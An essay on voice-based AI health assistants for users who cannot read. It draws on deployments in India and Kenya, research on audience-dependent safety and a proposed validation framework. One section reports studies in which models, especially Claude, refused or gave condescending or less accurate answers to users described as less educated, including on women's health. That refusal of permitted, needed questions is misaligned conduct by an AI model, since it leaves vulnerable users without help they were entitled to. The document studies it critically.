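ARMMAN, another Indian non-profit, has one chatbot for pregnant women and another for nurse-midwives dealing with high-risk pregnancies. ARMMAN passes questions outside the second chatbot's scope to doctors and public health experts. In Kenya, Jacaranda Health's PROMPTS service answers text messages from pregnant women and flags those who may need urgent care. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that PROMPTS receives 15,000 questions a day.

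This demand suggests that many women wanted answers they were not getting, which is the builders' strongest point. But the published accounts don't compare these women with women who had no chatbot, so it is unclear how many were better off for having asked.

### One answer, different listeners

A factually correct answer can still hurt the person who follows it. NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough* proposes judging advice by what happens when the user follows it. It gives the example of domestic abuse, where standard security advice can provoke retaliation if the abuser controls the victim's phone. Speech adds the risk of being overheard. Many Indian households share one phone, and a girl who asks it aloud about contraception may get a medically correct answer that her father can hear.

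Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure how much the safety of an answer depends on who receives it. (The similarly titled *Safety for Whom?* is a separate study of audio models.) They put typed questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in health care and finance invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation, illness and poor technical skills. Another AI model then scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular client. The scores were based on how likely and how severe any harm would be, and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards.

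The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. For clients of medium vulnerability, scores were about a point lower than for a generic user on health questions and almost the same on financial ones. The answers scored 5 or 6 for the least vulnerable clients.

The researchers then added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. For the most vulnerable clients, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. The facts that professionals considered most relevant worked about as well as those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, because the two lists largely overlapped.

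The direction of these results is more believable than their size. No human experts checked the AI judge's scores, and the judge may have scored answers lower partly because the clients' lives sounded precarious. The study did not use speech or real clients, and it did not examine reading ability separately from other disadvantages.

If an answer's safety depends on whether the user can read, a developer cannot judge it from the question alone. "Give the dose on the label" is useful only to a parent who can read. But a low safety score is not necessarily a reason to refuse. An assistant could help a parent who cannot read by asking for the child's weight and age and what is on the front of the bottle.

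### Should an assistant guess that someone cannot read?

A voice assistant might pick up signs of limited literacy from someone's vocabulary or how they describe a medicine. These signs are unreliable, since many fluent readers speak plainly or have strong accents, but models already respond to clues about who is asking. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that signs of ethnicity in the wording of a question changed the medical advice models gave for the same symptoms.

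In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested how telling a model about a user's education affects its answers. They put 1,817 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, adding a short description of the user to each question. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the description suggested little education. On science questions, the drop was clearest for Claude.

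Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.61% when the user was not described. The other two models showed no such increase. Claude's replies to less educated users were often condescending, and one described a question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". For some groups, it refused questions about anatomy, women's health and drugs, which such a user might badly need answered. The model could clearly have answered many of these questions, because it did so for other users.

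These results describe models from 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that their invented users were caricatures. Real users also rarely introduce themselves with a short biography. Haq and Saldías (*Dialect vs Demographics*, 2026) found that two small models refused more often when a user claimed to be Black, but almost never when the request was in African American English. A model's response to a stated identity is therefore a poor guide to how it treats someone whose identity is only suggested by their speech.

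A newer test suggests that outright refusal has become less of a problem for ordinary health questions. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 low-risk medical questions in many English and Chinese versions, some with precise medical terms and others in the looser language of someone who knows little about health. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models answered essentially all of them. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

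The simpler wording got slightly less informative answers from all five models. On a five-point scale, the answers scored an average of 0.12 points worse for leaving out important content such as warning signs and next steps. The researchers did not test whether this difference affects anyone's decisions, but an omission matters more to someone who cannot look up what is missing. Adding an instruction to keep the medical content the same for everyone improved the average answer from four models but made DeepSeek's slightly less informative.

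Other studies disagree about who gets worse service. In *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026), models scored slightly higher with patients described as having little education or low health literacy. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) found that Claude explained diagnoses at about a seventh-grade reading level to people with a high-school education or less, and at a twelfth-grade level to people with medical degrees. This kind of adaptation is useful as long as the model keeps the warnings when it simplifies the sentences.

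All these tests used text, and most of them varied education or health literacy, not the ability to read. They still give a reason for an assistant not to guess silently whether someone can read. If it wrongly infers that a woman can't read and shortens its answer, she has no way of knowing or objecting. *Ask or Answer* (2026) describes a system for correcting health misinformation that treats the user's health literacy as unknown and can ask a question before it replies. A voice assistant could do the same without asking anyone to admit that they can't read. For example, "Is there someone with you who can check the label?" gets the necessary information and wouldn't offend someone who can read. A developer could also have the assistant tell every user everything they need from the label, though this would make answers longer for people who can read.

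### How to give a risky answer aloud

A voice assistant can give one step at a time, wait until the user is ready and repeat the step on request. This should suit listeners like those in the earlier experiments who struggled with long spoken passages. But a user who has heard only the first step may begin before learning that the third requires an open window. The assistant should therefore give any warnings and list what the user will need before the first step.

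The warning "Keep the two bottles apart" is safer than "Never mix them", because a listener who misses the word "never" would hear an instruction to mix them.

Research on written warnings is not very encouraging. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged overconfident or otherwise risky replies. After two weeks, nearly all said they were more aware of AI's potential harms, but this did not necessarily lead to a discernible change in behaviour. Someone who cannot read would not gain even that awareness from a written flag. Spoken warnings would reach them, though people may stop listening if every answer begins with one.

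Nurses often ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words, a method called teach-back. It would suit a voice assistant helping a mother mix sugar and salt for a child with diarrhoea. If she says "six spoons of salt", the assistant can correct her before she mixes anything. Teach-back does not protect her from the assistant's own mistakes, because an assistant that gave her the wrong recipe would confirm it when she repeated it accurately. *DischargeBench* (2026) scored how well AI systems explained hospital discharge instructions, but the patients were simulated, so the scores cannot show how much real people would remember.

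An assistant can also repeat what it heard, so that the user can catch its mishearings. When an ASHA asked about a baby's slow breathing (*saans*), the speech recogniser transcribed the word as "mother-in-law" (*saas*). ASHABot replied that there might be a translation error and gave its interpretation of her question. When it could not answer a spoken question, it displayed its transcript, which helped users rephrase. Seeing these transcripts made some ASHAs avoid voice for critical questions. One who usually spoke to the chatbot preferred to ask her supervisor which vaccine to give. Their caution seems sensible, but a user who could not read the transcripts would not have had the same reason for it.

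An assistant for people with limited literacy would have to repeat the question aloud. With drug names, it should add what the drug is for, since a listener may not hear the difference between hydroxyzine and hydralazine but will notice if the assistant says "for blood pressure" when she has an itch. Much of the work on Polaris, a system that telephones patients, also went into clarifying what people said. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports that many of the system's apparent errors of reasoning begin earlier in the process, and argues for independent checks instead of relying on one model.

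Handing the user over to a person is the most obvious safeguard and probably the hardest to provide. ASHABot's nurse-midwives were busy and unpaid for the extra work, and they ignored most of its requests. Disha Didi's helpline solves the problem of missed chats but closes at seven in the evening. If 1% of the questions that PROMPTS receives needed a nurse, there would be 150 such conversations a day. For someone who cannot read, the handover should be a live call, because a written message or a list of telephone numbers would again require reading.

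### Hussein's framework

These measures protect different steps between the question and the injury, and an assistant that does well on one may fail on another. Osman Diriye Hussein of SIMAD University in Somalia has proposed a way of testing the whole sequence. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, divides the test into six areas:

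1. whether the system recognises the spoken words that matter medically
2. whether it preserves what the patient meant
3. whether its advice fits local medical practice
4. whether it recognises danger and can realistically hand the patient to a person
5. whether the patient understands the spoken answer and is able to act on it
6. who oversees the system, which affects all the other areas

Developers would first define what the system is for, and clinicians would decide which failures are critical. The system would then have to pass a separate safety gate in each area, and good results in one area could not make up for failure in another. For example, a system that scored 98% in five areas but recognised only 60% of emergencies would fail, despite an average of 92%. Hussein's own hypothetical example is a Somali-language system that checks on patients after surgery and performs well on average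 but misses a warning sign. That failure could be enough to prevent its use.

Hussein calls the framework an untested conceptual proposal, and nobody yet knows whether it is practical or would improve patients' health. It deliberately sets no universal numerical thresholds, which is reasonable because a reminder service and a system that checks on surgical patients need different standards. But this leaves the most contentious decision, how strict to make the gates, to whoever sets them. Strict gates could keep out a flawed system that is still better than having nobody to ask, while lenient ones could let in a bad system on the grounds that the local clinic is worse.

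The fifth area is the most relevant to limited literacy, and evaluating it requires listeners who cannot read.

### Who is responsible

The company that makes a model decides which languages it learns, how well it recognises speech and when it refuses. If the model leaves out warning signs when people ask in simple language, only that company can retrain it. The organisation that deploys the model chooses the source documents, the helpline's hours and how many conversations experts review. It also decides whose name to put on the service, which can affect how much people trust it, as the ASHAs' faith in anything connected with the government shows.

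Reviews are useful but can miss rare faults. ARMMAN's experts checked all of the first 500 questions and now check 5% each month. If they choose the questions at random, a fault has to occur about 14 times before they are more likely than not to have seen it. They could find dangerous errors sooner by concentrating on questions about doses and emergencies.

Intermediaries control what reaches the listener. An ASHA can play the whole answer aloud or shorten it, and she may notice that it doesn't suit the patient. But she is a volunteer with a few weeks' training, and it would be unfair to make her the main safeguard against a wrong dose. Some of the nurse-midwives worried about being held accountable for their replies, and most ignored questions they could not answer rather than admit that on record. A few felt less individually liable because ASHABot combined several people's replies, but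 this would also make it harder for a patient to find out who was wrong. Amrita Mahale of ARMMAN told IDR that accountability "remains an evolving area in AI-enabled healthcare".

Written terms and on-screen disclaimers do not inform people who cannot read them, and someone else may have tapped "accept" while setting up the phone. Reading the terms aloud would help only a little, since few people would listen to the end, and the ASHAs came to rely on their chatbot even after trainers had told them in person that it made mistakes. A disclaimer may help a company in court, but the company cannot reasonably count it as protection for users it knows cannot read. A short question at the right moment, such as "Did you say fifteen kilos?", would protect them more.
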